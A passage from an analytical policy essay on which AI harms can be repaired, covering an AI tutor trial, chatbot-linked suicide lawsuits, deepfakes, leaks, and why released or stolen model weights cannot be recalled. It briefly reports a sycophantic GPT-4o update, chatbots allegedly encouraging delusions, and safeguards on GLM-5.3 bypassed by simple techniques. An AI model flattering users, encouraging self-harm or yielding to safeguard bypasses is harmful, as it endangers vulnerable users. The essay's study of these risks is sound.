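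Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when they compared sections of the same course. A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students with access also took part less in online coursework. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

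Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant. If using it explained the whole effect of 0.29 standard deviations, those students would have had to lose nearly two standard deviations on average (0.29 divided by 0.15), enough to take an average student into the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe. Instructors may have taught differently once they had the assistant, or, with only 30 instructors, stronger classes may have ended up in the comparison group by chance.

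In its *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the University of Maryland tells instructors to use the assistant as a structured supplement to their teaching, so it kept the tool and changed the guidance. The tool's design may matter a great deal. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations where instructors designed their own AI tools, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. But Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, describes a study of 26,000 Chinese students that linked AI homework tools to 20% lower exam scores. That study compared users with non-users, who may have differed in other ways.

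A student can usually recover a lost term of learning if the school finds out in time, because she can study the material again or retake the course. But she may already have lost a scholarship because of her grade. University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* also describes plans to study whether the assistant affected students' chances of continuing their studies. Leaving university would be much harder to repair than a poor grade.

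### Deaths linked to chatbots

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility. It introduced parental controls in September 2025.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported that month. Their complaints accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company points to the protections it has built for younger users.

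These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what a conversation contributed to a suicide. But if the complaint in the California case is right, the company had the information it needed in time to act. A provider can change how a hosted chatbot responds to every user within days, but that does not repair the harm to families who have already lost someone.

### Images, personal data and stolen money

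A website can delete a sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual image of a real person, but not the copies people have saved. Fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, and The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views in the about 17 hours it stayed up. The Take It Down Act, a US law passed in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request, nearly three times as long as that post was up. Removal still helps, particularly when the image has reached only a few classmates. But a victim may be the last to learn of an image, and she can't report it until she does.

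Leaked personal data also spreads by copying, though some of it can be replaced. On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the fault. It later disclosed that the fault might also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. A bank can issue a new card, but no one can replace a leaked medical history or make an employer forget what it has read about an employee's illness.

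Money is easier to replace. The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of the exchange's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, using sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that only the use of the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI, so it is unclear how much of the loss to attribute to AI.

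A confirmed cryptocurrency transfer can't be reversed, as a bank payment sometimes can, but investigators may later freeze or seize some of the money. The exchange can also cover its customers' losses if it can raise enough money; otherwise the customers bear them. After hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the company replaced the missing reserves within three days, largely through loans and purchases.

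### Fewer openings for young workers

The effect of AI on young people's jobs is harder to detect than a theft or a bad update. Stanford's Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible drop in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also weakened in jobs with little exposure to AI.

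Four years after ChatGPT appeared, economists still disagree about whether AI has harmed beginners by reducing hiring. If it has, no single company can stop the harm by switching something off, because it results from thousands of separate decisions not to hire. Past recessions suggest that individuals can recover, though slowly. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who left college during a recession started on earnings about 9% lower and took around ten years to catch up. But employers start hiring again after a recession, and they may not do so if AI keeps doing beginners' work.

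| Harm | When people noticed | What stopped it | What was repaired | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flattering GPT-4o | Within about three days | Return to the previous version | The model | Effects of advice already taken |
| Robodebt | Warnings before launch | Government ended it after four years | Refunds; compensation until 2028 | Deaths and lasting illness |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Complaints for years; public in 2018 | End of the clawbacks in 2019 | Debts; at least €30,000 per recognised victim | Lost childhoods and family ties |
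| iTutorGroup's hiring software | When one applicant applied twice | Lawsuit and settlement | Under $2,000 each | The missed jobs |
| Maryland's AI tutor | After one term | New guidance; the tool remains | Possibly later teaching | That term's grades |
| Sexual deepfakes | Hours, or much later | Removal, copy by copy | Access to some images | Saved copies; humiliation |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Often only after the death | Safeguards; lawsuits continue | Protection for later users | The deaths |
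| ChatGPT data leak | Within hours | Service taken offline | The fault; payment cards | Privacy already lost |
| Binance theft | After months of preparation | Too late to stop the transfer | Customers' money, if the exchange pays | Money the thieves keep |
| Weaker youth hiring | Years later, and still disputed | No single means | Perhaps earnings, over a decade | Early experience |

### Repairable, final and doubtful harms

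Some of these losses can be repaired for the victim, such as a wrongly collected debt, an exposed card number or a stolen balance that an exchange replaces. Others are permanent for the victim, such as a death linked to Robodebt or the years a Dutch child spent in care, although the policies behind them can be corrected. Deepfakes, leaked medical records and the possible damage to young people's careers may be impossible to repair, because the harm spreads too far for anyone to contain or comes to light too late to measure.

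One incident can cause both repairable and irreversible losses, so it makes more sense to classify losses than incidents. Robodebt took a few hundred dollars from some people and contributed to the deaths of others. A regulator who labelled the whole scheme "repairable" because it dealt in money would have overlooked those deaths.

A loss can also become final because nobody stops it soon enough, so the speed of correction matters as much as the kind of mistake. If the Dutch tax office had cancelled a false debt within a month, the parent would have needed a refund and an apology. After several years of the same debt, she could have lost her job, her home and custody of her children. The inquiry found that many families had led stable lives, or had kept their problems manageable, before the tax office's demands.

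Harms in the doubtful group are not always worse than the others. A leaked list of email addresses may do little damage even though nobody can retrieve it. Harms belong in this group because a regulator can't count on finding the victims or knowing when the harm has ended. Comparing people who were given a tool with people who weren't can sometimes move a harm out of the group. If Maryland had given the assistant to all 40,000 students at once, a fall in grades would have looked like a weak year, and nobody would have had reason to connect it with the tool.

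### What an experiment owes the people in it

Medical researchers ask volunteers for consent, decide in advance when to stop a trial, and often arrange to compensate people it injures. Those who run local AI experiments that could cause irreversible harm owe their participants the same protections, with some adjustment to each.

Consent works best when people choose to use a product and know that it is on trial. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards, it planned an extra testing stage for users who volunteer. In Maryland, nobody had to use the assistant, but the university reports that the effects appeared even among students who had access and didn't use it. Declining to use a tool may not protect a student, therefore, if the tool changes how the whole class works. People depicted in deepfakes have no say, because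 someone else agrees to the software's terms.

People who depend on public benefits can't refuse a trial either, so a government needs safeguards in place of their consent. An independent body can approve the trial, claimants can have the right to a decision by an official, and the government can wait to collect a disputed debt until the appeal is decided. Robodebt instead put the burden of proof on claimants and treated those who failed to explain a discrepancy as owing the money. Claimants also bore the risk of a scheme whose possible savings went to the treasury.

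A stopping rule must specify what evidence ends the trial and who must act on it. There was plenty of evidence against Robodebt, but nothing obliged ministers to respond. A rule suspending collection after a set number of tribunal defeats could have ended the scheme years earlier. OpenAI has said it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user data look good.

Small trials are bad at detecting rare deaths and injuries. If none of *n* participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A trial in which 1,200 students have access and none comes to serious harm cannot rule out a rate of one in 400, or 100 cases in a university of 40,000. A sensible stopping rule is therefore based on warning signs that are more common than the harm itself. For a chatbot, these might be conversations about suicide that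 its safeguards handle badly, and for a debt system, a rise in successful appeals.

Compensation is faster and fairer if the organiser settles the terms before anyone is hurt. Robodebt's choice between a quick fixed sum and a full assessment is a reasonable model, though it came a decade late. Good records matter as much as money. The dispute over the 20,000 Dutch payments concerns whether the tax office had sent parents a warning letter before it stopped their benefits, and officials had assumed that their records of those letters were incomplete. If an experiment's organiser logs each decision and the reason for it, they can find the victims without making 70,000 people apply.

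It is still unacceptable to run a trial in which the organiser expects people to die. Strict duties for declared trials could also encourage companies to skip the trial and launch the product. Bartanen notes that every university is already experimenting informally with AI, and most will never learn how it affected their students' grades. Maryland did check, and received bad press for it. A fairer rule would impose the same duties on anyone who exposes people to a comparable risk, whether or not they call it an experiment.

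### Whether small harms add up

Critics of trial and error can argue that many small harms may do a society lasting damage, even if each could have been repaired. The Dutch case supports this argument, because each case was repairable on its own but together they exceeded what the government could repair in a reasonable time. Parents could object to decisions about their compensation, and officials dealt with these objections faster every year, but new ones kept arriving. According to the finance ministry, 4,734 objections were unresolved in April 2023, 8,587 at the end of 2024 and 8,703 a year later, even though officials had closed more than 11,000 in total by then. Judges set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083 of them.

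Small harms are also more dangerous when they fall repeatedly on the same people. A household can usually absorb one wrong demand for €500, but a series of them over several years can lead to arrears and then eviction. People who have been through this may stop asking for help. Parents told the Dutch inquiry that their children were afraid to approach the agencies meant to support them, which makes the original damage harder to treat. In Government of the Netherlands' *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025), ministers recognised the children's distress and announced further support, but some of those who need it no longer trust the government.

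Small harms do not always add up to lasting ones. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o before its next update, so the faults did not accumulate in the software, and the company gained a test for sycophancy. A term of poor teaching need not harm the next class if the university corrects it. Minor harms become lasting mainly when they arrive faster than anyone can repair them or keep hitting people who have not yet recovered. A decline in hiring young workers could outpace repair in this way without any employer intending it. A firm that turns away one beginner does little damage, but a whole industry that does so for ten years may run short of experienced staff.

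A regulator who reviews each experiment separately could miss the combined harm. If a hundred towns each tried a benefits system that wrongly accused 500 people, no single trial would look like a national scandal, but the 50,000 victims would outnumber those the Dutch government has recognised. Someone has to track the total and stop approving new trials when the people handling complaints from existing ones are falling behind.

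## Why released or stolen model weights cannot be recalled

A regulator's order to suspend a hosted system can cut off every user the same day, but it doesn't affect copies of the weights that other people already have. Those copies are ordinary computer files that work as well as the original.

### Four powers that a host gives up

A host has the four powers in the table only because every request passes through its own computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss these powers in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

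| Power | While only the host has the weights | Once someone else has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can examine every request | It sees only the traffic on its own service |
| Refusing users | It can check identities and close accounts | It can refuse new downloads, but anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Patching | One update reaches all users | Each holder decides whether to install the update |
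| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | It can delete its own page and ask other sites to do the same |

Once a single copy of the weights is outside the host's control, the host can still protect and supervise the people who stay with its service, who may be most users. But it can't supervise anyone who uses the copy, and people planning something harmful have the most reason to use it.

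OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day because it hosted the model. It has no such control over gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, at more than 3 million a month. One company's servers may download the same files many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of people or lasting copies. But even if one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would be more than 3,000 new copies every month.

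### From the first download to permanent copies

A developer who publishes weights by mistake can undo the release if nobody has downloaded them. After the first download, whether the model remains available depends on what other people do with the files.

Some people who have the files upload them again, to other accounts and sites. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) measured this for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged versions, or about 2.4 for each original. The people who modified the models and the people who repackaged them were mostly different, with an overlap of only 24%. Deleting the original therefore leaves the repackaged versions in place, usually under someone else's account.

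Most repackaging involves compression, which stores each weight with less precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits easily on a laptop. The compressed model is usually a little less accurate. Compression makes a recall harder because the new file no longer matches the original and many more people can run it.

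Other users train the model further, for example on legal documents or a minority language. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face were of fine-tuned models, which someone had trained further on examples of a particular task. Another 16% were of models that had received more general training, and 4% were of compressed versions. At least 7% of downloads were of models two or more steps removed from the original. Each derived model has its own name and often its own owner, who may not know that the developer of the original wants it gone.

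Users can also merge models, combining the weights of two or more into a new one that inherits abilities from each. 10a Labs counted 547 merges in its sample. A merged model has no separate part that someone could delete to remove one of the original models, so recalling that original completely would require deleting the whole merged model, including whatever others contributed.

Finally, people keep copies on their own disks and company servers, where nobody else can count them. A complete recall would have to reach every copy. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy and each is 99% likely to delete it on request. If they decide independently, the chance that they all delete it is about 1 in 23,000, and the model can spread again from a single remaining copy.

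But storing a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a large consumer hard drive. Even with the weights compressed to 4 bits each, running the model would take about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, far more than a single AI chip has. For the next few years, most people who could store such a model will have to rent computers to run it.

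### Three attempts at recall

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that about a week later, someone posted the complete model on the online forum 4chan through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central site that Meta could ask to delete it. Others quickly put copies on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing software. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

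Meta could act against copies on ordinary websites. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository that it accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, so one notice can cover many copies when they are on the same company's site. The notice could not remove the BitTorrent copies or those on private computers. That July, Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to the public.

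Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, which its researchers published on 15 April 2024 and deleted within hours. The next day, in a post quoted by Android Authority, the team apologised for accidentally missing a required test for toxic answers. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft was also in a weaker legal position than Meta, because its licence let anyone redistribute the model.

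Businesses also continued to offer WizardLM-2. OctoAI, which ran AI models for paying customers, had added it before the withdrawal. The company kept it available and published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Another provider, DeepInfra, lists a smaller version on an undated page, *WizardLM-2-7B*, which also advertises a Qwen3 model. Alibaba launched the Qwen3 series in April 2025, so customers could still use the withdrawn model at least a year later.

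In the third case, Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, nearly two years after its publication. Stanford researchers had found child abuse images in a database used to train such models, and one of the researchers, David Thiel, wanted the affected models withdrawn. Runway told reporters that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, according to the ABC News article *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The model was still on Civitai, another site for sharing models, along with hundreds of models derived from it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Civitai told the article's writers that it would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse.

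One of the three companies acted within hours, another after weeks and the third after almost two years, and in each case the model remained available elsewhere. Acting within hours failed for WizardLM-2, which Microsoft had publicized, but it might still work for a model that nobody has noticed.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of a model's copies survives a removal. 10a Labs counted the copies that people had made, so its total would include any that were later deleted. One account in its data had uploaded 936 repackaged models when the data were collected, and both the account and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. A follow-up study could look for those 936 models on other accounts and sites. It would miss private copies, but it would show how much a large removal reduces public supply.

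### Theft, leaks and imitation

A developer can also lose control of a model it never meant to publish. An outsider who breaks into its computers and copies the weights gets the entire model, without the filters and monitoring on the developer's service. Bengio and colleagues note that a thief, unlike the developer, has no reputation or business to protect by using the model safely. A stolen model is also likely to be more capable than those already available to download, because companies tend to keep the weights of their best models private.

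Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is only moderately reassuring, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Research cited in the same review suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years.

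Employees and business partners can steal or leak model weights without breaking in. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. The files described hardware and software and did not include a model, but an insider with access to weights could copy those too. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had given the customer the files, as Meta had given LLaMA to researchers.

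Distillation, training a new model on another model's answers, requires no access to the original model's weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers generated about 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a chatbot called Alpaca on top of LLaMA. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, mentions that Alpaca soon went offline because of incorrect and troubling answers. The examples and the training code stayed public, so others could repeat the work.

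Distillation produces an imitation of the original model. The imitation tends to be good at whatever the questions covered and weaker elsewhere, and making it requires a starting model and the computing power to train it. But it may be good enough for a particular purpose, and the original developer has no control over it. If its maker publishes its weights, nobody can recall those either.

A host has a better chance of stopping distillation than theft, because collecting answers takes time and leaves records. It can close suspicious accounts, but it can't retrieve answers already collected. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of gathering more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an active legitimate user could easily exceed.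 To detect a campaign like this, a host has to look for patterns across accounts instead of heavy users.

Anthropic's accusation is about millions of answers, while Meta and Mistral lost weights through people they had trusted. Protection against break-ins would not have prevented any of these losses. To keep a model recallable, a developer also has to limit who receives the files and monitor how customers use the hosted version.

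### Protection before release

Anyone with the weights can remove or switch off the developer's safeguards, so the most durable protection may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers can try to do this by filtering the training data, for instance by removing papers on making pathogens more dangerous.

The best evidence comes from biology, where O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed material relevant to biological threats. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and this effect withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after the main training. This makes sense because someone retraining a filtered model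 has to teach it the missing knowledge rather than just undo a safeguard.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when developers remove an entire area of science or engineering. It gives little lasting protection when it targets simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language, or narrow scientific topics. Models can also infer facts that appear in no single training document, and nobody can yet predict reliably when they will do so.

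The results also depend on the details of the filter. Filtering took O'Brien's team less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. OpenAI researchers tested a filter on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. OpenAI nevertheless reported that versions of gpt-oss deliberately retrained for misuse did not reach its threshold for high capability. The model's limited ability may therefore have done more than the filter to keep it below the threshold, and a more capable model would lack that protection.

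O'Brien and colleagues found that even when filtering succeeded, their models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. Filtering therefore gives less protection when the missing material is easy to find but hard to understand.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot tried filtering for computer security, where harmful skills are hard to separate from useful ones. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. Until then, people could use the model only through Moonshot's services. TechNode reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

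Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the practice tasks used later, when the model learned by trial and error. It removed that material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend what any AI could do in cyberattacks.

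The company then compared the filtered model with a version trained on the full data. Each had three attempts at writing a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks. The filtered model, which the company published, failed twice as often but still succeeded in 81%.

That is also far above the 33.3% score of its predecessor, Kimi K3, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Other improvements in training raised the model's attacking ability by much more than the filter lowered it. The filtering still put K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which people could already download and which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

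Moonshot's comparison tested the model as published, so it doesn't show how much of the lost skill would return if someone trained the model again on security material. The results from biology suggest that removing a whole field makes a filter last, but Moonshot could not remove programming from a model that it sells largely for programming. Filtering also hinders defenders, because the people who repair software need a model that can find its flaws. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old programs that rarely get a security review.

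The experiment is still useful because few developers have published a direct comparison with and without a filter. However, Moonshot had to train a more dangerous version for it, which it did not release. If somebody stole that version, the filtering would have achieved nothing, so a company that filters for safety also has to guard or delete the unfiltered weights.

Releasing a model in stages is another precaution, but its effectiveness depends on what the first users receive. Meta first released LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, but it gave them the files and lost control of the model within a week. Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for less than two weeks before anyone could download it, and during that time it could still have changed or cancelled the release. A longer hosted stage would give outside testers more time to find problems, especially if the developer also let some of them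 retrain the model on the developer's computers.

### Whether bans and hosting rules can work as a partial recall

Governments could ban a released model or require websites to remove it. Supporters can argue that this amounts to a partial recall, because many people will stop using a model that is illegal or hard to find. There is some evidence for this. Of the 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards that 10a Labs examined, 43% mentioned Ollama, which lets people install a model with a single command, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications also rose as Ollama matured, before the biggest increase in the supply of modified models. If convenience affects use this much, removing a model from the most convenient services should reduce its use.

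But users can move to another site if its rules are looser or its staff don't know what they are hosting. After Civitai deleted thousands of models that generated images of real people, volunteers put copies on Hugging Face and built a separate website to help others find them. 404 Media reports in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not reveal the copies. Websites can share digital fingerprints of banned files and block exact copies automatically, but compressed or retrained versions have different fingerprints.

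Licences give developers even less control. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A developer can enforce a licence only if it can discover the breach and bring the user before a court.

A legal ban would probably work better for large models than for small ones. Most users of a model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro need a cloud company to run it, and authorities can find and penalize such companies. If the law had prohibited WizardLM-2, commercial providers would have had good reason to drop it. A small model can run on a laptop without a provider, and the police would have to search the laptop to find it. Even for large models, a ban applies only in the countries that adopt it. TechNode reports that Huawei has already adapted its own AI chips to run K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese user could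 run it without American hardware.

Bans also tend to stop legitimate users before dangerous ones. Universities and established companies would comply, and the public would lose their research and products. Someone planning a serious crime is the least likely to delete a file because the law requires it. For example, if a model has 100,000 ordinary users and 100 who intend harm, a ban that persuades 95% of the ordinary users but only 20% of the dangerous ones to stop would end nearly all legitimate use and leave 80 dangerous users.

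Whether removal is worthwhile depends on how many people it takes to do the damage. Much of the harm from sexual deepfakes comes from large numbers of casual users, many of whom would not bother to look for a banned tool, so hosting rules could prevent much of it. But if one capable person could carry out an attack with a downloaded model, 80 remaining users are nearly as bad as 100. Removal would then delay an attack slightly at most, so the important decision was whether to publish the model.

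## How the harm from released weights changes over time

A copy of a model's weights can last indefinitely, but the harm it adds changes over time. The LLaMA files that leaked in 2023 still work as well as they did then, but they would add almost nothing to an attack today because anyone can download a far better model for free. The added harm depends on what attackers could do without the model, how much computing power they need to run it, and whether their targets have improved their defences.

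*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the open release of a dangerous model a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk is irreversible in the sense that misuse remains possible for as long as copies of the model exist, but the expected amount of misuse may be higher or lower in five years than on the day of release.

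### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools allow. If people can already download a model that is good at finding software flaws, publishing another of the same quality adds little to what attackers can do.

The AI company Thinking Machines applied this test to its open-weight model Inkling. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the model to bring out the worst it could do. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

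One objection to this test is that small increases accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree to tolerate a 5% increase, and every new model makes attacks 5% more successful than the best open model before it did. After ten releases, attacks are 63% more successful, though every developer has stayed within the limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have passed this test even though it was far better at writing attacks than its predecessor.

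Developers could meet this objection by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of two years earlier. Thinking Machines itself considers it "important but not sufficient" that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities available. It also checked whether Inkling was easier to customise or use for harm, since anyone may be able to use an ability in a newer model that only experts could get from an older one.

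### The gap between open and closed models

If open models soon match the best closed ones, withholding one company's weights delays the harm only briefly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap is longer in cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the leading open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

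It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the later figure. AISI measured lags in cyber capability of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for two released in 2026. The two organisations used different tests, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

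*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates such a lag. It came out on 23 July, while Moonshot was still hosting Kimi K3 and four days before it published the weights. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, which the most capable models achieved in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

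The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended businesses whose network an attacker has already entered. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

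Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing hosted models, but Epoch AI's researchers also got working attacks from GLM-5.3. A judgement that open models lack some ability can go out of date within weeks, but any weights published because of it stay public.

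### The cost of running a model

The hardware that large models need limits the harm at first. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. But this barrier gets lower as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of the best AI systems.

Prices for rented models have also fallen. AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for $85. A released model can therefore become more dangerous just because more people can afford to use it.

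### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's argument depends on distinguishing the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, so a government can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. A government that wants to keep novices from getting help with an attack on the power grid has to restrict models at a fixed level, and it must watch more and more people as those models get cheaper to build. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed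 less and less uranium, until inspectors had to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner supports some delay. She wants developers to keep withholding frontier models for a while and to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, since both lengthen the buffer. The extra time helps only if people use it for defence, for instance by helping the operators of power and water systems rebuild their security.

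Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders such a buffer. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it limited access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later with a similar ability to build attacks. Each flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number found doesn't show how much safer the software became.

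Four months may be too short for many organisations. Toner accepts that buffers could be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once, and that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

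### Commey's model of who gains

Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get an equivalent. Commey (2026) analyzes this effect mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Skilled attackers may steal a model, imitate one or use a foreign release, while a small hospital's security team may have none of these options. Withholding can then delay defenders longer than it delays the most dangerous attackers.

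Each group in the model obtains a substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. The chance that a member of the group has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Publishing the weights raises that chance to 100% at once, so the capability it adds at time t is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), the results are as follows.

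| Years after the decision | Attackers with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Release adds to attackers | Release adds to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 85% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 0.06 | 0.12 |

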